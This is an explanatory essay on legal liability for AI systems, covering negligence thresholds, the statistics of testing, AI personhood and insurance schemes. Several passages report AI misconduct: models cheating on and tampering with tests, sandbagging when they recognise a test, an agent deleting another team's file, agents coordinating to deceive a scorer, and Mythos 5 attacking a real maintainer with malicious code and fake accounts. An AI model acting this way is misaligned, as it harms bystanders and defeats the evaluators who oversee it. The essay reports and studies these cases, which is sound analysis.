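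Victims would lose their claims when a careful person could also have failed, even if the machine should have done better. Suppose a child runs out 120 feet ahead of an automated car that normally stops in 100 feet, but a software fault delays the brakes and the car hits her. No human could have stopped in time, so by human standards the car wasn't negligent. Abbott would eventually judge machines against other machines, for example by comparing a self-driving Audi with a self-driving Volvo. The child would then have a good claim, but Abbott acknowledges that this change could be decades away in some industries.

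He is more wary of averages when the defendant is human. If a driver skids on black ice, where the self-driving system does worse than people, he doesn't want a court to hold her liable merely because the system is safer in general. He would ask how the system would have handled that patch of ice. A legislature could likewise apply the lighter standard to suppliers only in conditions where the system outperforms people. If it doesn't outperform them in rain, suppliers would remain strictly liable for crashes in the rain, which would give them a good reason to stop the software from driving in it.

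Averages can also hide who benefits. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, imagines a diagnostic tool that greatly improves detection of a condition in men but barely improves it in women. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 women and 1,000 men have the condition. Doctors working alone miss 100 cases in each group, while doctors using the tool miss 98 women and 40 men. Before the tool, a woman could sue if her doctor missed something that a reasonable doctor would have caught. Now the doctor has reasonably relied on a tool that is more accurate for both sexes, so the 98 women can't recover from the doctor in negligence, even though the tool prevented only two missed diagnoses among women.

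Selbst writes about the doctors who use AI, not the companies that supply it. Abbott's rule would help some of these women by letting them sue the supplier if a competent physician would have caught the condition. A rule based only on the tool's overall accuracy would give them no remedy.

In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that a single figure for net risk can't show whether an automated vehicle is acceptably safe. One problem is finding a fair comparison. A company might test a new car with modern safety equipment on empty city streets in fair weather, then compare it with the average human driver, whose car is 12 years old and who sometimes drives in snow or while drunk. The type of road matters too. In Pennsylvania, the most dangerous type has about five times as many deaths per mile as the safest. Abbott supports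 his case by comparing one death in about 130 million miles on Tesla's Autopilot with one in about 100 million for human drivers, but a difference in roads could easily account for that gap.

Another problem is what Koopman and Widen call a risk subsidy. Suppose a company's automated cars have 10 percent fewer deaths than the average vehicle, but only because they all have automatic emergency braking, and the same car is more dangerous with the computer driver on than with a human driving. The car might still pass a carelessly written test because it is safer than the average human-driven vehicle. The driving software would then get the lighter standard under Abbott's proposal even though it made the car more dangerous. Courts could address this by comparing the software with a human driving the same car in the same conditions, though suppliers would need much better data.

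Even a fair comparison wouldn't show who gets hurt. In one of Koopman and Widen's examples, total deaths fall by half, but every victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another, pedestrian deaths fall by 90 percent, and all the remaining deaths happen because automated vehicles roll through stop signs. They doubt that the public would accept either result. They also point out that someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide", because courts don't excuse people for having a good record.

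Like Abbott's rule, their preferred rule would hold the manufacturer liable when a computer driver does something that would be negligent in a human, partly because this is a cheaper way to settle ordinary crashes. But they would also keep product liability available. Victims could then use Abbott's simple test without anyone first having to prove that the machine is safer than a person.

### Diamantis's combined rate

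In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) relies on accident rates more heavily than Abbott does. He thinks a purely human baseline would set the bar too low, because AI can and should outperform people at many tasks. A purely AI baseline is often impossible, because there may be too few comparable systems. He would therefore combine the two and count an AI system as negligent if its injury rate is higher than the overall rate for all humans and AI systems doing the same activity.

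If AI systems drive a share a of the miles, the combined rate is

(1 − a) × human rate + a × AI rate.

Suppose humans cause 4 injuries per million miles and AI systems cause 1. When AI drives a tenth of the miles, the combined rate is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7. When it drives half of them, the rate is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. A new system that causes 3 injuries per million miles would pass a test against the combined rate in the first case and fail it in the second, assuming it drives too few miles to change that rate. With a fixed human baseline of 4, it would pass in both cases.

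This is an improvement because the standard rises automatically as good systems spread. It could also simplify litigation, since anyone injured by a system that fails the test could recover damages without proving what went wrong in their own accident. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI* notes that states already collect much of the necessary data.

But the standard rises only if there are several AI systems to compare. If one company supplies every automated car, the average combines only its record and that of human drivers, so its rate exceeds the average only when it exceeds the human rate. A sole supplier at 3 injuries per million miles would pass whether its cars made up 10, 50, or 99 percent of traffic.

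Diamantis also says the standard would encourage firms to release all and only the systems that make people safer overall. This isn't quite right either, because whether a system makes people safer depends on which drivers it replaces. A system with a rate of 3 would fail against a combined rate of 2.5, even if all its customers had previously driven themselves with a rate of 4.

The biggest drawback is that people injured by a system that passes can be left without a claim against the firm. Diamantis told Corporate Crime Reporter that a firm would escape liability even if its self-driving car malfunctioned and killed someone, as long as the AI causes fewer accidents than the current baseline. Abbott would let the victim's family argue that a careful driver would have avoided the crash, but under Diamantis's standard that argument wouldn't help them.

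The table compares the three rules for a car that has passed both Abbott's test and Diamantis's. As in the break-even calculation, strict liability covers every accident the machine causes.

| What the car does | Strict liability | Abbott | Diamantis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits a white car that a careful driver would have avoided | Supplier pays | Supplier pays | Victim unpaid |
| Hits a child whom no human could have avoided, because of a software fault | Supplier pays | Victim unpaid until courts compare machines with machines | Victim unpaid |
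| Causes a crash that neither a human nor another machine could have avoided | Supplier pays | Victim unpaid | Victim unpaid |

The all-or-nothing result also means that a small difference in injuries can cause a large difference in liability. At a combined rate of 3.7 injuries per million miles, the limit over 100 million miles is 370. A firm whose cars injure 360 people pays for none of the injuries, but if they injure 380, it pays for all of them. A firm near the limit would have a strong incentive to prevent a few more accidents, or to dispute how the state counts them.

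Liability would give a firm well below the limit almost no incentive to make its cars safer. Suppose its cars injure 100 people over 100 million miles, against a limit of 250, and a $1 million software repair would prevent 50 of those injuries. At $100,000 per injury, the repair would prevent $5 million in harm, so skipping it would be negligent under Learned Hand's formula. A strictly liable firm would make the repair to save a net $4 million. Under Diamantis's standard, the firm would save $1 million by doing nothing, and the 50 people would have no claim against it.

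## What a passed test shows about later harm

A legislature that reduces liability after a passed test is predicting that the system will do little harm from then on. For the invoice agent, the harm in a year is

payments made × share misdirected × average loss per misdirected payment.

The clerks' exam measures none of these directly. To infer the share of misdirected payments from the exam score, the legislature has to assume that the exam covered the situations that cause losses and that the agent behaves the same way at work. It also has to assume that the exam was long enough to reveal rare failures, that the developer didn't tune the agent to the questions, and that nothing important changed afterward.

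### What the exam leaves out

A test is valid for a purpose if its scores support the conclusion people want to draw from them. The clerks' exam might be valid for deciding whether an agent can match invoices to orders, but not for predicting fraud losses. On an exam with 100 invoices, two agents could both score 98 even if one entered two dates wrongly and the other paid two forged invoices for $40,000 each.

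A test can also omit a dangerous case because nobody thought of it. In *An Education Theory of Fault for Autonomous Systems*, Smart, Grimm and Hartzog (2021) describe a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that sucked up the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. Paramedics had to free her. They suggest that the designers may never have considered people who sleep on floor mats. A vacuum cleaner could pass every test involving chair legs and still injure someone sleeping on the floor.

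Sometimes the agent gets the right answer in a way that would be impossible at work. One version of this is what NIST, the US government's standards institute, calls "solution contamination", where an agent solves a test task with information it wouldn't have in the realistic setting. If the invoice agent found the examiners' list of forgeries on the test computer, it could get full marks without inspecting any invoices.

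The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that every leading model it examined cheated on its cybersecurity tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI used another AI model to look for cheating in the records of each run, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because this monitor may have missed some cases. An examiner who misses cheating will record the resulting score as genuine.

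The difficulty of the test tasks also matters. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 leading models multi-step tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the code that checks the work. Models that almost never took the shortcuts on standard tasks took them more often on harder versions. Thaman suggests that training suppresses cheating only while the model can still solve the task honestly. If that is right, a test using tidy invoices would be weak evidence of how the agent behaves when a supplier's records are a mess and the payment is due within hours.

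Thaman also found that simple security measures in the test environment cut the rate of exploits by 88 percent without making the models less successful at the tasks. The rate therefore depends partly on the computer system around the agent. The bank that deploys the agent may set that system up quite differently from the examiners, which makes the model's test score harder to apply to the bank's use of it.

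### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

Even a perfectly chosen set of questions might measure only capability, which is what a system can do. Harm also depends on propensity, which is what the system tends to do in use. A clerk who knows how to verify new account details but rarely bothers could still pass an exam that tells candidates to verify them.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which directly measures models' propensity to cheat on ordinary tasks. It reports how often 20 models cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that had to free up space on a shared computer system deleted a large file that another team was still using. The agent had completed its task, so a test that checked only the free space would have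 passed it.

The cheating rates ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Capability alone doesn't explain the differences. GPT-6.2 Astra is among the strongest models available, but xAI's Grok 4.7, at 50.9 percent, cheated more than any of the four open-weight models (models that anyone can download) in the test. The worse agent could even score higher on a capability exam, because successful cheating raises a score.

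A low cheating rate doesn't show that a model behaves well in other ways either. Gray Swan also tests resistance to indirect prompt injection, the trick that cost the bakery its money. Faisal reports that the ranking flips on that test, with Google's newest Gemini models among the strongest. A legislature would need the prompt injection ranking to address forged invoices and the cheating ranking to address agents that delete other people's files.

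A serious incident at AISI in July 2026 showed the gap between knowing and doing. AISI was testing whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet, and the testers had switched off its usual cybersecurity safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI reports that this did no real-world harm.

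In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the model. The researchers took the model's summary of its work from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person. They then either let the model continue, with simulated tools so nobody could get hurt, or asked it directly about the attack.

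After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would be harmful and out of bounds. But when it resumed the task with all 16 additions, it kept attacking in every run. A section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in the experiment often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said attacking would harm real people.

Mythos 5 would have scored well on a test that only asked about the ethics of the attack. The experiment shows that correct answers about harm can be poor evidence of how a model behaves, even when the questions describe the exact situation it is in. It covers only cybersecurity challenges, with safeguards off, so it doesn't show that an invoice agent would behave as badly.

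A clean record can also mislead when it depends on practical obstacles. In another experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 tried in 60 percent of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. But GPT-5.5's reasons for holding back were mostly practical obstacles, whereas Claude Opus 5's were mostly that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5's rate may therefore not stay at zero once somebody removes those obstacles.

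### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose the examiners fix all this by writing realistic invoices, including clever forgeries, and watching what the agent does. If it processes 1,000 invoices without misdirecting a payment, how high could its true failure rate still be?

Let p be the chance that the agent fails on any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that would produce such a clean run only 5 percent of the time:

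(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 1,000 trials and no failures, the upper bound is 3/1,000, or 0.3 percent.

A run of 1,000 clean trials can't rule out, with the usual confidence, that the agent misdirects 0.3 percent of payments, though the true rate could be far lower or even zero. If the agent makes 10 million payments a day, a 0.3 percent rate would mean 30,000 misdirected payments. At an average of $500 each, customers would lose $15 million daily.

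To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the examiners would need 30 million clean trials. This may be feasible for software, because a computer can generate invoices and check payments around the clock. But the trials have to be independent and resemble real use. If the examiners show the agent the same forgery a thousand times, they learn mostly about that one forgery. Fraudsters also don't choose invoices at random. They keep trying until one works, then send it widely.

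Physical systems are much harder to test in bulk. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same formula to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars did no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

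That is the best case, in which nobody dies. If the cars kill people at the same rate as human drivers, estimating that rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same hundred cars. Injury rates are easier to test because injuries happen more often. Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles without an injury could show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. A threshold based on injuries may therefore be workable where one based on deaths isn't, but anyone using it would have to assume that cars with few injuries also have few deaths.

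Even when failures are common, a small sample can leave it unclear whether a model meets a legal limit. Gray Swan estimates that Claude Opus 5.5 has a cheating rate of 4.1 percent, but Faisal gives the confidence interval as 1.2 to 7.8 percent. If a statute set the limit at 5 percent, the model would pass on the estimate, but its true rate could easily be above the limit. The legislature would have to decide whether that uncertainty should favor developers or victims. Requiring the whole interval to fall below 5 percent would protect victims and give developers a good reason to pay for longer tests.

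### Training for the test

So far this section has assumed that the developer doesn't try to influence the test result, but a developer that gains from a pass will work to get one. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people rely on them for control. Goodhart's law, as people usually state it, is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

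Suppose the exam's forgeries all hide their instructions in white text on a white background. The developer trains the agent to ignore white text, and its score jumps. Fraudsters then switch to tiny gray text, and the bakery is no safer. If passing would save the developer $20 million a year in damages, spending $5 million on this kind of preparation would pay off even if it prevented no fraud.

Volkswagen shows how far a company may go to pass a test. In 2015, American regulators accused it of fitting diesel cars with software that recognized when they were undergoing a laboratory emissions test. The software turned the pollution controls fully on for the test and reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software. Researchers had exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on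 the road.

Passing the laboratory test allowed Volkswagen to sell the cars, but it didn't protect the company from claims. In 2016 Volkswagen agreed to a settlement worth up to $14.7 billion in the United States. If passing had also protected the company from liability, car owners would first have had to prove that the test result was fraudulent.

AI models can also behave differently when they recognize a test, even if nobody programmed them to. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore couldn't tell whether newer Claude models had improved.

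If a developer can retake the exam, even a weak agent can eventually pass without any trick. An agent with a 10 percent chance of passing each time has an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of passing at least once in 20 independent attempts. Retakes also weaken the requirement of a clean run of 1,000 invoices. An agent that fails on 0.3 percent of invoices has only a 5 percent chance of a clean run on one attempt, but a 64 percent chance of at least one in 20 attempts.

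Retakes can make a pass almost useless as evidence of safety. Suppose 10 of 100 agents are safe, and a safe agent passes 90 percent of the time while an unsafe one passes 10 percent of the time.

| Attempts allowed | Safe agents that pass | Unsafe agents that pass | Share of passing agents that are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 20 | 10 | 79 | 11% |

Ten percent of the agents were safe. If each agent gets 20 attempts at the exam, a pass raises the probability that an agent is safe to only 11 percent.

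A sensible rule would still let developers retest a model after fixing the underlying problem. Testers could require developers to register every attempt and write new questions each time. Gray Swan already keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in models' training data. These measures would help a good deal, but a developer could still build its own imitation of the test and tune its model on that.

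### After the test

The 3/n rule does not apply to a system that changes. The inference from failure-free miles works "assuming invariance in a system and the way it is used", as the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini puts it in an exchange quoted in Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. AI developers update their systems all the time. If a car company replaced its driving software every month and had to start counting again, it would need about 15,000 cars driving nonstop to reach 275 million miles before the next version.

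Discarding all earlier test results after a small update would be too strict, since most of them would still be relevant. But neighboring versions of a model can behave very differently. In the 100 scenarios that Järviniemi and colleagues ran, the rate of attempted attacks rose from 0 percent for GPT-5.5 to 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra, though the last figure is the hardest to interpret because GPT-6 Astra's reasoning usually described its simulated tools as fake. The rate fell from 60 percent for Mythos 5 to 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1. In both model families, one version's result would have been a poor guide to the next version's behavior.

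A system can also become more dangerous without any change to the model. Suppose the agent could only prepare payments for a human to approve when it was tested, but the bank later lets it send up to $50,000 by itself. The same mistake could then cost much more. The Decoder reports a similar warning from AISI that cheating could have worse consequences as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often. An agent that did well with bakeries might also do badly with new users, such as a law firm that holds clients' money in dozens of separate accounts.

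Copies of an agent also share its flaws, so they can all fail at once. Suppose 10,000 bakeries each employ a human clerk, and a new type of forgery has a 1 percent chance of fooling any one of them. If the clerks judge independently, about 100 will be fooled, and at $40,000 each the bakeries will lose about $4 million in total. Suppose instead that the bakeries all use the same agent, which has a 1 percent chance of containing a flaw that the forgery exploits. There is then a 99 percent chance that no bakery loses anything and a 1 percent chance that all 10,000 lose $40,000 each, a total of $400 million.

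The expected loss is $4 million in both cases, so a threshold based on averages would treat the agent and the clerks alike. The difference might matter to the victims of the $400 million loss, especially if the developer couldn't pay for all of it. Real copies of the agent wouldn't all respond identically, because a model's output varies from one run to the next, but a shared weakness would still make the losses occur together.

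Copies can also affect each other, which a test of a single agent can't detect. Faisal recounts another cybersecurity test in July 2026, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were meant to work separately. They found a bulletin board they hadn't been cleared to use and posted over 70,000 messages there, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

### What a driver's license does

Defenders of liability thresholds can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that tests for humans are crude too. A driving examiner typically watches a candidate for less than an hour, often in daylight and decent weather, while the candidate is on their best behavior. Candidates don't have to drive 275 million miles without a death to get a license, and those who fail can try again.

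Driving tests work for people partly because examiners know a lot about people before the test begins. A teenager who stops for a pedestrian in a blue coat will also stop for one in a costume, and has a strong personal interest in avoiding a crash. Smart and colleagues point out that people in a new situation can rely on a basic understanding of the physical world, which they thought autonomous systems lacked in 2021. This difference has probably narrowed, and a defender of capability tests could reasonably expect it to narrow further.

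The bigger difference is that a license permits someone to drive but doesn't excuse them from paying for a crash. A licensed driver who carelessly hits a cyclist owes the same damages as an unlicensed one, and a surgeon can't defeat a malpractice claim by showing a medical license. If the examiner passes a bad driver by mistake, the people that driver injures can still sue, so the driver still has a reason to drive carefully.

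A threshold that removes liability takes away both of these protections exactly when the test was wrong. If an unsafe agent passes the test and the pass brings full immunity, the developer saves money by leaving the flaw alone and its customers bear the losses, as with the car firm that skips a worthwhile software repair under Diamantis's standard.

A mistaken pass matters less if passing only loosens the liability standard, as under Abbott's rule, but some victims would still lose their claims because of it.

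Tests still work well as minimum requirements, because a failure is often more informative than a pass. An agent can reject a thousand forged invoices and still have a weakness that accepting a single one would prove. A regulator or certification scheme could therefore keep an agent off the market until it passes, without changing who is liable.

Tests are also useful evidence in court. Smart and colleagues propose treating a failure to test a system in foreseeable situations as a kind of fault. Under that approach, the bakery's lawyer could ask why the developer never tried an invoice with hidden text. The developer could also produce its test records, and thorough testing would help it show that it had taken reasonable care.

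The people monitoring the agent can also use a test result to decide when to worry. If 1,000 clean trials put the upper bound on the rate of misdirected payments at 0.3 percent, and the agent then misdirects 60 of its first 10,000 real payments, or 0.6 percent, either the test didn't resemble the work, the agent has changed, or fraudsters have found a new trick. The bank could lower the agent's payment limit immediately, before it knows the cause.

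Courts also make mistakes. Jurors decide what reasonable care required after a few days of testimony about one accident, and an exam with 30 million trials may well be a more reliable measure of the agent's average performance. But if a jury wrongly clears the developer, one bakery loses its $40,000 and the next can bring better evidence, whereas a mistaken pass affects every customer until somebody withdraws it. A legislature could reduce this risk by making each pass expire when the developer updates the agent or when losses exceed the predicted rate, though such a pass would be worth much less to developers.

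## What happens when the AI system is the defendant

If the legislature in the invoice example made the agent the defendant once it passed the clerks' exam, the bakery would have to bring its $40,000 claim against the agent instead of the developer. A person or company would still have to act for the agent at nearly every step of the lawsuit.

### Suing a program

A lawsuit begins with service, the formal delivery of court papers to the defendant. Companies name someone to receive them, and a statute could require the same for an agent. Someone must then hire the agent's lawyer and decide whether to settle. If the developer does this, it will run the defense of a case in which it has no money at stake. The developer would also control the agent's memory and instructions, so a court would have to order it not to change them until someone has questioned the agent about the payment.

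If the bakery wins, it needs something to collect. Hadfield and Koh, quoted in Brensing's *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026), argue that legal personhood for agents would require assets in the agent's own name that a court could seize. An ordinary payment agent has none, so the most valuable thing within reach may be the model itself. Courts do sometimes proceed against objects, as the US Supreme Court did in an 1828 case against 422 casks of wine. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) explain in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that these cases decide who gets an object when its owner is absent or unknown, without treating the object as responsible. Seizing the model would therefore take property from the developer, whom the statute was supposed to release from liability. If the agent owned itself, as Hubbard proposed for machines that pass his test, selling it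 to pay the bakery would look uncomfortably like selling a person.

A court could also try to punish the agent. In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, Ehrett (2026) wonders whether a court might order corrective training, or order a model's retirement as a kind of "death penalty". Either might prevent further harm. But the developer would pay for the training or lose the income from a retired model, so most of the punishment would fall on the developer. That could be a strong incentive if the model earned billions, but the bakery would receive no compensation.

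### Which copy owes the money?

The statute would also have to specify which copy is liable, a question Hubbard raises. Ehrett asks whether the responsible entity would be the underlying model, which runs across many data centers, or the interface the victim used. The answer affects how much victims can collect.

Suppose the developer runs 10,000 copies of the agent, and the statute requires $5,000 of funding for each. If every copy is a separate defendant, the bakery can collect only $5,000 of its $40,000 claim from the copy that paid the invoice. If the copies are a single defendant, that defendant has $50 million and can pay the bakery in full. But if the same forgery fools the agent at 2,000 bakeries, the claims total $80 million and each bakery gets $25,000.

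Developers also routinely delete copies, often as soon as a task ends. If deletion ended a copy's legal existence, a developer could end a lawsuit against that copy by closing a program. Developers can also merge two models by averaging their parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and someone would have to decide whether the merged model owed the debts of both.

Company law has workable answers to these questions. A company keeps its debts when its whole staff leaves, and when two companies merge, the surviving one owes the debts of both. A legislature could likewise make the legal person an entry in a register with a fund attached, so that copying or deleting the software left the legal person unchanged. The fund would then in effect be the defendant, and its size would matter far more than anything about the program.

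### A defendant with too little to lose

An underfunded defendant can't pay its victims after an accident, and it also has too little reason to prevent one. The economist Steven Shavell analyzed this second effect in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A defendant can't lose more than it has, so it ignores any part of a possible harm that exceeds its assets.

Suppose an AI system has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $100 million in harm, and a $500,000 precaution would cut that chance to 0.2 percent. The precaution reduces the developer's expected damages by

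(0.01 − 0.002) × amount at stake.

A developer that is liable for the full $100 million takes the precaution because it saves $800,000 a year in expected damages. If the AI system is the only defendant and its fund holds $5 million, the saving is only $40,000, so a developer that looks only at damages skips the precaution. It avoids spending $500,000 a year but exposes other people to an extra $800,000 of expected harm. If the accident happens, the victims get five cents for every dollar they lost.

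The precaution would pay for itself only if the fund held at least $62.5 million ($500,000 ÷ 0.008). A real developer would also worry about its reputation, so $40,000 understates its incentive. But with a $5 million fund, the developer would spend the money only if it expected a disaster to cost it at least another $57.5 million in lost business.

### Electronic persons

The European Parliament raised the idea of an AI defendant in a February 2017 resolution on robotics, which asked the European Commission to consider several approaches to liability. One, which Ehrett quotes, was a legal status that would in the long run make the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The resolution also listed compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, a public register linking each robot to its fund, and limited liability for manufacturers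 that contributed to a fund or bought insurance.

In April 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics objected in an open letter to the Commission. They argued that the Parliament had overestimated the capabilities of even the most advanced robots and that science fiction had distorted its picture of them. They also found no legal model that fit. Treating a robot as a natural person would give it human rights, while treating it as a company would assume that people represented and directed it.

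The complaint about capabilities is now dated, since AI agents can do much that robots couldn't in 2018. But the point about companies still holds. Making a payment agent more capable doesn't give it any money, so somebody still has to fund it.

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant had made a more detailed case in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). They accepted that lawmakers could make AI systems legal persons, but called it "morally unnecessary and legally troublesome". They reviewed earlier cases in which artificial legal persons had led to abuse, and warned that people could use electronic persons as liability shields. The combined accident rate Diamantis proposes suggests that he is willing to let some victims go uncompensated, but not because a firm has made a machine the defendant in its place.

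The Parliament later abandoned the idea. In October 2020, it recommended that any new liability rules start by clarifying that AI systems have no legal personality.

### Insurance and the Turing Registry

The obvious fix is to require someone to insure the AI system for the full harm it could cause. The insurance would then pay for harm up to the policy limit. Its effect on care depends on whether the insurer can observe the precaution and charge less for it, as Shavell pointed out. The table uses the same $100 million accident, assumes that the developer pays the premium, and leaves out the insurer's costs and profit.

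| Insurance cover | Does the insurer check for the precaution? | Premium without it | Premium with it | Developer's saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | Yes | $50,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| $100 million | No | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| $100 million | Yes | $1 million | $200,000 | $800,000 |

The developer buys the $500,000 precaution only in the last case. In the second case, victims collect everything they're owed, but the accident remains five times as likely as it would be with the precaution.

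Full insurance cover may also be hard to buy. Car insurers can rely on most of their customers not crashing on the same day, but an insurer covering 10,000 bakeries that all use the same AI agent could face claims from all of them at once.

In *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences*, Karnow (1996), a San Francisco lawyer, designed a more ambitious scheme called the Turing Registry. He expected programs from many sources to work together and change as they did so. After an accident, a court would have to identify the proximate cause, meaning the contributing cause it holds legally responsible. Karnow thought this would be impossible with so many changing programs involved. He also saw no use in blaming the programs themselves, because the law didn't recognize them as able to defend a case or pay damages.

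Under his scheme, a developer would submit its agent to the Registry, which would examine which decisions the agent could make alone, how well it responded to remote instructions, and how quickly it would shut itself down after entering another network. The developer would then pay a premium based on the risk, and the Registry would insert an encrypted certificate into the agent. Airlines, hotels and other businesses would admit only certified agents to their computer systems, so developers would have to join.

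If a certified agent contributed to an accident, the Registry would pay without asking who was at fault or which cause was proximate. If the scheme covered the bakery, the bakery would only have to show that a certified agent had sent its money to the fraudster. It wouldn't need the developer's files or an expert on hidden text.

Despite its name, which Karnow took from William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*, the Registry does not depend on whether a machine can pass for a human. A liability threshold would shift liability away from developers once their systems were capable enough, whereas under the Registry developers would pay higher premiums for more capable systems. Karnow assumed that a more intelligent agent, which could handle more situations and was harder to control, would be riskier.

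Karnow acknowledged the scheme's limits. It might not cover people outside the network, such as residents who lose power when an agent diverts their electricity, and the Registry might cap its payments for each agent, site or event. He also compared identifying a program that keeps changing to "nailing Jell-O to the wall". To address this, he proposed putting the certificate on every message an agent sends and having other systems reject messages without one. For the invoice agent, the Registry could then check the payment order that reached the bank, even if the copy of the agent that sent it no longer existed.

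Setting the premium is the harder problem. Karnow compared the Registry to a life insurer, which doesn't need to know when a particular customer will die. But life insurers have long records on similar people, while the Registry would have to price each new model before it had a history of claims. Developers would have a good reason to improve whatever the examiners could measure, but little reason to pay for a precaution the examiners couldn't see, unless later premiums rose after accidents.

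Like ordinary insurance, the Registry doesn't require the agent to be a legal person. A legislature could also keep the developer liable for whatever the insurance doesn't cover. Karnow would still let a damaged business sue a programmer who designed an agent to cause the damage.

### Companies with human owners

An AI system could also act through a company, which can already own property and appear in court. According to Brensing, the legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2016 that an autonomous system could in theory set up an American limited liability company, because the law doesn't expressly require a human to do it. A year later, Lynn LoPucki warned that such companies could help people evade responsibility and hide illegal business.

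Brensing tries to meet that objection with two companies. The AI system would run an operating company that holds assets and answers for the system's actions. A holding company controlled by a human would sit above it, with formal liability and the power to veto decisions or shut the system down. Brensing reports that a pilot using limited companies in the European Union is under development.

This would at least tell the bakery whom to sue. Brensing argues that responsibility is harder to locate today because it is spread among developers, operators and data suppliers. That criticism is fair, but a named defendant is only useful if it has money. If the holding company has $100 million of its own and owes whatever the operating company can't pay, the arrangement solves both the money problem and the incentive problem. It does so because a wealthy, human-controlled company is liable, and the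 AI system's own status contributes very little.

Brensing is less clear about how victims would reach that money. He says the holding company keeps formal liability, but he also relies on courts to pierce the corporate veil, or ignore the legal separation between a company and its owners. Courts might do so if the owners had set up the operating company to escape their obligations. Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, says in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* that whether liability passed up to a parent company would depend partly on whether the companies had observed corporate formalities. To protect the parent company, a well-advised developer would observe those formalities and put $5 million in the operating company.

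### An agent with something to lose

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, considers future AI systems with goals of their own, which may conflict with what people want. If such a system has no rights, people can switch it off or take whatever it produces. It then has little to gain from cooperating and may have a reason to strike first, and people have the same reason to act against it. Salib and Goldstein would give these systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs done to them. Both sides could then gain from repeated trade, and would lose those gains by fighting.

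Suppose an AI system earns $2 million a year and can keep it, but could steal $5 million today and lose all its future contracts. Ignoring interest, it would earn more by staying honest if it expects to keep working for over two and a half years. If the law let people take its earnings, it would have no such reason not to steal. Legal duties matter too, because few people would sign a contract with a partner they couldn't sue.

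This is the best argument for making an AI system a defendant, because it explains why a judgment might change the system's behavior. But it only applies to a system that has lasting goals, values its future income and expects the courts to protect it. It also addresses deliberate wrongs better than mistakes. In the bakery example, the invoice agent made a mistake because a fraudster tricked it, and having savings wouldn't have helped it recognize the forgery.

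The argument doesn't solve the money problem either, since a system with $2 million in savings can't pay for $100 million in harm. It also doesn't give the developer a reason to buy the $500,000 precaution. But it doesn't require releasing the developer from liability, so a legislature that found it persuasive could hold both the developer and the system liable.

The post *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* also raises the worry that personhood could let AI systems legally accumulate resources and concentrate power. A richer AI system could better compensate its victims but would also make this worry more serious.

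### How the law has responded

So far, courts and legislatures have mostly treated people and companies, rather than AI systems, as the defendants. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal applied existing law to reject the airline's argument that its chatbot was a separate entity. It treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, or giving false information through a lack of reasonable care. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the website more than another. It awarded Jake Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

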